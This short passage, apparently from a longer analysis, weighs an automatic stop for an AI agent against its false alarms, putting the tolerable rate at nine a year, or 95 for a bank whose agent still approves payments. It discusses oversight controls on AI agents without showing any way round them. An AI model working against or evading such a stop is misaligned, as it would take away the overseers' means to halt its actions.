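The automatic stop is then worth having if it raises no more than nine false alarms a year. On the same assumptions, a bank whose agent still approved payments could tolerate up to 95.
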